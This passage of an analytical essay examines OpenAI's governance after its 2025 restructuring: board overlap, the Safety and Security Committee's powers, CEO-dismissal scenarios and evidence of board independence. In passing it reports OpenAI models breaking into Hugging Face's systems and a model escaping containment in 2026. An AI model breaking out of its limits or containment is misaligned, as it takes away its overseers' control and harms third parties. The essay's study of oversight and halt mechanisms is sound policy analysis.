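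But the company's board itself decides which directors count as independent. Six of its nine members have reported commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, so a director whose firm buys from OpenAI may help judge a colleague in the same position.

The company must also have a nominating and governance committee of only independent directors, which excludes Altman. Because the Foundation appoints the directors, the committee can do little more than recommend candidates. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to have such a committee, though the Foundation's board chooses its own members and an independent search would matter more there. According to the September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the company's committee existed or said who sat on it.

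Another term protects the Foundation from losing control through new shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that can vote on the election of directors, to give existing shares such a vote, or to issue more Class N stock. The exception is Class B common stock, which the company may authorise freely and issue to pay for acquisitions. This is odd, because Class B shares would hardly need an exception if they could never vote on directors. They may get that vote only if the Class N stock disappears, but the memorandum contains no explanation. In any case, new ordinary shares of any class that can vote on removals would reduce the Foundation's 26 per cent and make it easier for others to reach two-thirds.

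The Foundation also has to give the California Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it agrees to certain changes, including a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, and any amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court in San Francisco, but cannot simply refuse permission.

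### Was the October 2026 deadline met?

Both states wanted some Foundation directors to stay off the company's board. Delaware's terms set a minimum of two by October 2026. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, counted as one, and Christiano became the second in September, which met the condition. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described both men in November as observers on the company's board, not members.

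California's wording is more ambiguous, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the charity). If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors then in office had to give up a company seat, and none did. OpenAI seems to have read it that way at first, since its structure page said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. If "current" refers to the deadline, Christiano meets the requirement. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to both attorneys general, and there is no public sign that either disagrees.

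The rule was meant to ensure that two people at the Foundation owed nothing to the company's shareholders, and Christiano serves that purpose at least as well as a transferred director would have. But the overlap between the boards is slightly worse. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, compared with eight if an existing director had moved and Christiano had also joined. Every member of the company's board is also a Foundation director.

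### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee belongs to the Foundation and has strong legal powers over products. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive or someone he designates normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, demand safety measures, and halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions concerning safety and security.

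On those subjects, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. On other subjects, they weigh the two against each other.

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and must receive whatever the company's directors receive. The other members may sit on both boards, and in November 2025 three of the committee's four members did. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so the nine directors who sit on both boards could probably change this committee's membership. The memorandum requires advance notice to the California Attorney General of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership.

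The scope of "safety and security" remains unclear because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. None of the published terms lets the committee dismiss the chief executive or replace a company director. If the committee concluded that the chief executive was hiding test results, it could stop the model, but it would have to persuade one of the two boards to act against him.

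### Who chooses the Foundation's directors?

Every check described so far depends on the Foundation's board, and the memorandum gives no outsider a say in who joins it. Neither attorney general can nominate or veto a Foundation director. California's list of changes that require 21 days' notice does not include new Foundation directors or changes to the Foundation's own election rules. The Delaware summary says more loosely that the attorney general will get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". But Not For Private Gain, which compared the two full texts, treats the notice rules as the same except for a California clause about moving the headquarters.

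The attorneys general have some power after an appointment is made. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the charity, its mission and the public, and an attorney general could sue if they appointed people who plainly worked against the mission. A lawsuit might work against a corrupt appointment, but it would be a poor remedy if the directors appointed a series of respectable people who all happened to be reluctant to challenge the chief executive.

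At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, a separate trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The trust is designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders control the shareholder votes that fill the other three seats. The trustees do not sit on the board they help to appoint, whereas most of OpenAI's Foundation directors do. But someone still has to choose the trustees. The founders helped to select the first ones, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

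### The attorneys general's case for the settlement

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, compared the settlement with OpenAI's earlier plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and by that standard she won a great deal. Her office spent more than a year on the review and hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before profit, and she wanted the charity to keep control of the company and get fair value for what it gave up. She said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

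On the podcast, Whitmer gave another argument for keeping the Foundation's power over board seats. Attorneys general have far more authority over charities than over ordinary companies. They can use that authority to influence a company that a charity controls, but they lose most of that influence if the charity loses control. Because the Foundation kept the right to choose directors, a public official can still question whether it is choosing them properly. Whitmer, who had opposed the restructuring, thought the settlement was certainly better than the earlier plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

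The attorneys general can meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, but their influence depends largely on whether they use their position. Bracy reports that California's attorney general, responding to a public records request, has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Bracy does not say what the investigation is about.

### The case against overlapping boards

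A director who sits on both boards must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests at the company, except on safety and security matters, and must judge at the Foundation whether the company's board is serving the mission well enough. If someone at the Foundation proposed removing one of these directors from the company's board for neglecting safety, that director and eight colleagues who also serve on both boards would hold nine of the Foundation's eleven votes.

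Not For Private Gain argues that if the overlapping directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That power would still protect the directors themselves, because neither large shareholders such as Microsoft nor a buyer could vote in a new board. It can also keep out an investor who cares only about profit. The campaigners cite a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI, which Musk was then trying to buy, was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit.

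The critics also have smaller complaints. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps give it, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee the company. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

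OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Its strongest argument is probably that directors who sit on both boards are better informed about the company. The directors of 2023 complained that they did not know what the company was doing, and a Foundation board with no ties to the company might know even less. However, Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. If observers can learn enough to oversee a company, the Foundation does not need nine directors with votes on both boards to stay informed.

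Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity tax law at UCLA, considers the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also serve the company, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### November 2023 under the new rules

In 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman from the board and from his job as CEO in one day. Under the present rules, different groups make those two decisions.

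The company's board now decides whether Altman remains chief executive. Shopifreaks, citing Schizer's analysis for Musk, reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to dismiss him. It also reports that Altman would have needed only two supporters to keep his job when the company had seven voting directors. But six of those seven were nonemployees, so the other four could have dismissed him with exactly two-thirds of the vote. Either the rule requires more than two-thirds, or this secondhand account is mistaken. Both versions require six votes on the present board, which has eight nonemployee directors.

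| Question | November 2023 | Now, with eleven Foundation directors and nine company directors |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | A majority of the nonprofit board | Six of the company's eight nonemployee directors |
| Does Altman vote on his dismissal? | Yes, while he is still a director | No |
| Who can take away his seat on the company's board? | The company had no separate board | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the shares |
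| Does Altman vote on that? | – | Yes, as a Foundation director, unless he has to step aside |
| Who can take away his nonprofit seat? | Four of the six members | Six of the eleven, if the majority rule still applies |
| What can shareholders do about directors? | Nothing formally | Remove up to three company directors a year |

If D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had been the company's only nonemployee directors in 2023, the new rule would have made it easier for them to fire Altman. They could have done it without Sutskever, whose vote would not have counted because he was an employee. But two seats are reserved for directors who serve only the Foundation. If Toner and McCauley, who had both worked on AI policy, had held those seats, neither could have voted on whether to dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano hold them today, so the two directors with the fewest duties to shareholders have no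 vote on dismissing the chief executive, the decision that mattered most in 2023.

Dismissing Altman would be much harder with today's boards. Suppose the Foundation's directors split six to five against him, and the six include Kolter and Christiano. Only four of the company's eight nonemployee directors would then want him out, two short of the number required. But the six Foundation directors could use their majority to remove three of his four supporters from the company's board, assuming the Foundation decides such things by simple majority. Four of the five remaining nonemployee directors could then dismiss him.

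This would be legal but slow and unpleasant. The Foundation's board decides whether to remove a company director, so if the notice rule in the 2016 bylaws still applies, every Foundation director, including Altman, would get at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting. His opponents would have to remove three colleagues before they could remove him. They could avoid giving notice by first removing all five directors who oppose them from the Foundation's board by written consent, as in 2023, but the plan would be harder to keep secret among eleven people than among six.

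There is a reasonable argument for making dismissal this difficult. WilmerHale's review criticised the old board for acting in haste, and a rule requiring six of eight votes would force directors to persuade nearly all their colleagues. But it would also let three directors protect a chief executive whom the other five no longer trust.

The directors' duties would differ too. The old charity's directors could dismiss Altman for the sake of the mission alone. The company's directors may disregard shareholders' interests only on safety and security issues, and the old board's stated reason for dismissing him was his lack of candour. If the company's directors treated a lack of candour as an ordinary management problem, they would have to consider what his departure might cost the shareholders. If he had misled them about safety tests, they might be able to treat it as a safety issue and ignore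 that cost. The published terms do not settle which category a dismissal falls into.

Pressure would start before the vote instead of after it. Three loyal votes among the eight directors would block Altman's dismissal, so if exactly six directors opposed him, his allies could save his job by changing one mind. After a dismissal, they would need to change a few more. The reported two-thirds rule covers only dismissal, so rehiring him would presumably take an ordinary majority. If three of the six changed sides, they and his two remaining supporters could bring him back.

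Employees could still threaten to resign together, and Microsoft or another rival could still offer to hire them. Neither state's settlement addresses this. Verfassungsblog (2026) concludes from the events of 2023 that corporate governance can only partly restrain profit motives, and attributes the board's defeat to pressure from Microsoft. The staff's threat to leave was at least as important, but the conclusion still holds under the new rules. Investors have also gained a formal means of pressure, because they could threaten to remove three of the directors who had voted against Altman.

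Altman's supporters would still have no vote on the replacements. As in November 2023, to get a board they liked, they would have to persuade the Foundation's directors either to appoint it or to resign in favour of people who would.

### What a stock market listing might change

Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had not decided when to sell shares to the public when it announced its confidential filing in June 2026. The Foundation's right to appoint directors has no expiry date and would survive a listing unless the Foundation agreed to change it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this publicly, and to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights would also survive.

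A stock market listing could weaken the Foundation's protection against removals. Issuing new shares would reduce its 26 per cent stake, and the Foundation may also sell shares to pay for its charitable work, for which OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment in 2025. The table again assumes that each share has one vote and that removal takes two-thirds of all shares.

| The Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director it supports |
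|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

The more the Foundation gives away, the easier it becomes for other shareholders to remove the directors it has chosen, though it could still choose their successors. A wide public sale would also tend to make removal harder, because many small shareholders never vote, and unvoted shares would count against a removal that needed two-thirds of all shares.

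Lawsuits would be easier to bring if OpenAI were listed. Shareholders in a private Delaware public benefit corporation need at least 2 per cent of the shares to sue over whether the directors have respected its stated purpose, which would be $20 billion of stock at the $1 trillion valuation Bracy mentions. In a listed one, $2 million of stock is enough. A pension fund worried about safety could then sue, and so could investors who thought the directors had sacrificed too much profit on matters outside safety and security.

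Investors may also object to the supermajority rule that protects Altman. Shopifreaks cites a 2024 report by ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, as finding that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules. The comparison is loose because such rules usually cover shareholder votes on mergers or bylaws, not a board's vote on its chief executive.

Stock exchange rules on independent directors exempt companies in which one holder controls more than half the votes for directors. The Foundation would probably be such a holder. If so, the only binding requirements for an independent majority and an independent nominating committee would be the ones the attorneys general negotiated.

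The company's share prospectus and later filings would give the public more information about its board, and might include who recommended each new independent director. Every company director so far has also sat on the Foundation's board, so these filings could reveal much about how the Foundation chooses its own members, though they would not have to cover directors who serve only the Foundation.

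## Whether the board has acted independently of management

If OpenAI's directors approve everything management proposes, they may be doing what management wants regardless of their own views, or they may simply agree. Management may also drop ideas it expects them to reject. If a hospital's chief executive hears over lunch that the board dislikes her plan for a private wing, she will probably never put it to a vote, and the minutes won't record the disagreement.

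### What would count as evidence

Suppose an independent board refuses one major proposal in 20 and a captured board refuses one in 200. The independent board has a 60 per cent chance of approving ten proposals in a row, and the captured board a 95 per cent chance, so ten approvals are only weak evidence of capture. A refusal is much stronger evidence of independence, because an independent board is ten times as likely to refuse a given proposal, unless management privately wanted the board to refuse.

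The useful cases for judging the board's independence are decisions that the directors initiated themselves and that denied management something it wanted. When a regulator or the chief executive raised the matter, a board controlled by management would probably have acted the same way.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that a power to stop an AI system is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. It warns against counting stops, since frequent stops can indicate either a vigilant overseer or a company that keeps producing things that need stopping. It favors counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

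In the table, "strong" means a captured board would have been unlikely to act this way, and "weak" means it might have. "None" means a captured board would have done the same, or the directors had no known part in the decision. The first row is for comparison.

| Case | Who started it, as far as is known | Cost to management | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | Sutskever and the outside directors | The chief executive's job | Strong, but most of those directors have left |
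| Refusal of Musk's offer, February 2025 | Musk made the offer, and Altman refused first | None | None |
| Decision to keep nonprofit control, May 2025 | Two attorneys general and other critics | The structure it had planned | None |
| Two delayed model releases, dates unknown | The Safety and Security Committee | Time, but nobody has said how much | Weak |
| Response to the security incident, July 2026 | Management | Slower research | None |
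| Training pause, August 2026 | Management, under its own safety policy | High | None |
| Training pause, September 2026 | Apparently management | Lost training time | None |

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI's board announced a plan that would have ended its control of the business. The charity would have received shares in a new public benefit corporation and spent its money on charitable work. Investors had reason to like the plan because, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*, they worried that the board's commitment to safety might lead it to decisions that hurt their returns. OpenAI was then reportedly seeking $40 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

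Under the plan, the directors would give up the power to dismiss the chief executive, which directors who wanted to keep a check on management would not normally volunteer to do. This does not prove that management had captured them, because a director could honestly believe that a very rich charity would do more for humanity than a poorer one that controlled an AI company.

In May 2025 the board dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and holding talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Either state could have sued to block the restructuring, and Musk was also challenging it in court.

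Management lost something it wanted, but outsiders forced the change. Even a board that always obeyed Altman would have had reason to back down, because a long fight with two states could have delayed the investment OpenAI needed. The reversal is good evidence of the attorneys general's power over OpenAI, but it would be evidence of the directors' independence only if some of them had opposed the plan before the states objected, and their discussions are not public.

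### Musk's takeover offer

Three months before that reversal, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Altman publicly rejected the offer before the board had answered, and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. The board formally refused later that week. Taylor told the jury in 2026 that the offer had surprised him. He said that for-profit investors buying a charity seemed "contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

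The board had good reasons to refuse Musk's offer. Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, told Meyer that the directors would need a reason unrelated to money to hand the charity's assets to someone with different goals. The refusal is weak evidence of independence, because an independent board would almost certainly have said no, but so would a board controlled by Altman, who loathed Musk and was loathed by him.

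Deciding how much the charity should get from the restructuring was a harder test of the directors' independence, and they now had Musk's bid to compare it with. In October 2025 the charity got a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, worth roughly $130 billion, and kept control. The stake was worth more than Musk's offer only because OpenAI's value had risen. At the $300 billion valuation the company was seeking in February, it would have been worth $78 billion, which is $19 billion less than the offer. The directors could argue that keeping control was worth at least the difference. Without a record of the negotiations, outsiders cannot tell whether they pushed management for more.

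### Schizer's criticism of the directors

Schizer, Musk's expert witness, thought the charity's directors had bargained badly. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said the charity gave up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return.

The reported reply came from Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, rather than OpenAI's. Jackson pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. He put the charity's stake at about $200 billion and asked whether any part of its mission was unaffordable. Schizer answered that the charity could have had more money.

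The size of the stake shows that the charity is rich, but it doesn't show that its directors got a fair price. A bad deal would also be weak evidence that management controlled them, since inexperience or a shortage of money would explain it just as well. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were on the board when Microsoft invested in 2023, and they voted to dismiss Altman later that year.

Schizer's opinion on candour bears more directly on independence. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

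If those assumptions are right, the directors who kept Altman in 2024 tolerated conduct they should not have. But Schizer's role was to interpret the facts, not to establish them. Altman denies deceiving the board, and the jury never decided whether he had. OpenAI defends his candour mainly by citing the WilmerHale review and Taylor and Summers's public defence of him.

### Two delayed releases

The best evidence that the current board has acted independently comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, and that waiting for this information had also delayed models. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

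The committee started these delays itself, and a late release usually puts an AI company at a disadvantage because its rivals keep releasing models. It does not seem to have wanted publicity either, since the public learned of the two requests only through the trial.

Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. The delays may predate the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the settlement largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

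Holding back a finished model for two months while management wanted to release it would be strong evidence of the committee's independence, but asking for three more days to read test results while engineers were still fixing faults would hardly have inconvenienced management. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the requests were too small to argue over. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, although he was under oath.

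The informal questions may matter more than the two formal requests. Rosenbacke and colleagues want overseers to count changed decisions. A question would meet that test if it led the company to strengthen a safeguard, but not if the company only sent more documents and released the model a week later.

### The security incident of July 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was carrying out a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The company also said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls, according to SecurityBrief US.

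In these statements, management investigates, chooses the controls and reports to the committee. The committee may have asked for more than management offered, but OpenAI did not describe any decision the committee made.

What the committee knew beforehand matters more. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in May, and Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about these or about earlier failures. OpenAI has not disclosed the answer. If the committee wasn't told, its legal powers were useless because it did not know there was anything to stop. If it was, it let the tests go on, which might have been reasonable at the time, since OpenAI's own staff had not understood how serious the signs were.

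### The training pauses of August and September

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, an unreleased model that might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had to do this under its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on what it must do as its models become more dangerous. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns.

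The pause delayed the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. The company also estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the amount being monitored. If the directors had imposed these burdens on an unwilling management, that would have been strong evidence of their independence.

But management appears to have imposed the pause on itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as the company's own decision and mentions neither the board nor the committee. Managers deserve credit for following their own policy when it requires such a sacrifice, but an independent board is supposed to matter when they would rather not follow it.

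Toner welcomed the pause. She argued that AI companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In August OpenAI seems to have acted mostly by choice, although it had just suffered a very public security failure and investors were expecting a share sale.

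TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models after a separate containment failure on 20 September. Paul Christiano had joined the committee eleven days earlier, but no published evidence connects him or the committee with the decision to pause.

Directors can also influence a decision without appearing in the announcement. Management may have paused in August because it expected the committee to insist. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest, and that the milder ones work because banks know the strongest could follow. It would help to know when the committee became involved. If it asked for a pause on 1 August and management announced one on 7 August, that would be much stronger evidence of its influence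 than if it first heard about the pause on 6 August.

### The coalition's criticisms and OpenAI's replies

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed how OpenAI had kept its promises to the attorneys general. It gave the company some credit, and marked the promise that the committee could halt releases as kept because of Kolter's testimony. Its main complaint was about the charity's staff. The charity had no chief executive and made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations, and the coalition found no evidence that anybody worked full-time on overseeing the company.

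OpenAI Group PBC must give the charity the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the agreement requiring this is secret. The coalition therefore rated that promise "potentially noncompliant". OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee.

Taylor's testimony comes closest to a reply. When a lawyer asked him whether the charity had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the charity was a "grantmaking organization".

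Taylor is right that the charity does not need a second research laboratory, but it needs a way to check the first one. Surgeons make a hospital's operations safe, yet its board would be foolish to rely only on them for the death rate. Taylor's description is also hard to reconcile with the OpenAI Foundation's statement in September that the committee provides "governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI".

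The coalition also objected that the two boards were almost identical, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both. *OpenAI Report Card*, which other critics published about a year after the settlement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". OpenAI's best argument for the overlap is that shared directors are better informed. If so, it is even more important to know what they were told before July 2026.

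*OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement. The critics say Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras, and they call the deal self-dealing. An independent board would have kept Altman and D'Angelo out of the vote and taken outside advice on the price. OpenAI's board may have done both, but the public does not know who voted.

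Directors can also show independence by objecting when management cuts something the mission needs. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. There is no public sign that the board objected. It may have raised the matter privately, or agreed that other teams could do the work.

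### The missing annual report

The settlement also requires OpenAI Group PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026 and appears to have published none by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The report is late if "at least annually" means within twelve months of the restructuring, but not if it means once in each full calendar year, since the first of those ends on 31 December 2026.

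For now, there is no official account of what the board or its committee did during 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee learned of each incident, what it did in response, and when and how it has delayed releases. It also wants to know how the shared directors handle conflicts between their two roles, and whether the charity's board has its own lawyer.

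The company writes this report, not the charity, so even a detailed one would be management's description of the people meant to oversee it. A separate statement from the committee, with dates, would be better evidence.

### Why powers on paper and their use diverge

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed OpenAI's board much more favourably. It scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. OpenAI got 90 per cent for having a board committee that oversees risk, tying with the South Korean company Naver for the highest score. Nine of the twelve companies got 10 per cent or less. OpenAI earned its score because its Preparedness Framework lets the committee demand information from management and lets the board reverse management's decisions.

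OpenAI did much worse on risk governance as a whole, scoring 35 per cent, with zero for internal audit. It got 50 per cent for having people who can challenge management, because an internal safety group reviews the evidence but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents. They warn that their method may overrate a company that makes detailed promises but does not keep them, and underrate one that does more than it publishes. Their score and the coalition's criticism can both be right, because a committee can have excellent powers but nobody to help it use them. Mission statements are an even poorer guide. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity in the statements Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, but Stelling and colleagues gave them 12, 35 and 49 per cent respectively for risk governance.

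OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the published version still dated from April 2025. It did not mention that OpenAI now had two boards, or that the committee could halt a release. OpenAI had also intended to add safeguards for the most dangerous category of model before any model reached it, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had added them. The committee oversees the company's safety processes, so it could have insisted on an update, and it may have tried.

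Such gaps are partly practical. A committee of part-time directors can stop only what it hears about, and its most visible power, halting a release, applies late in a model's development. The July incident happened during internal testing, when there was no release to halt. The scope of the committee's approval right is not public, so it is unclear whether it covered those tests.

Strong powers are also risky to use. A director who blocks an important product can expect angry staff, worried investors and perhaps a fall in the company's value. The directors of 2023 used their strongest power, and most of them lost their seats. Their successors know this and may reasonably prefer to ask questions and accept the answers.

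Drawing on research on institutions, Rosenbacke and colleagues add that organisations sometimes create committees and policies because these reassure outsiders, and then carry on much as before. This can happen without anyone intending it. As an example of an unused power, they cite the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, which had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

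OpenAI's committee could test its powers by ordering a halt to a training run as a drill. An outside observer could record who received the order, whether anyone argued and how long the run took to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts the technical part of stopping a run at 35 seconds from the halt order. A drill would also show how long a problem takes to reach the directors who might order a halt.
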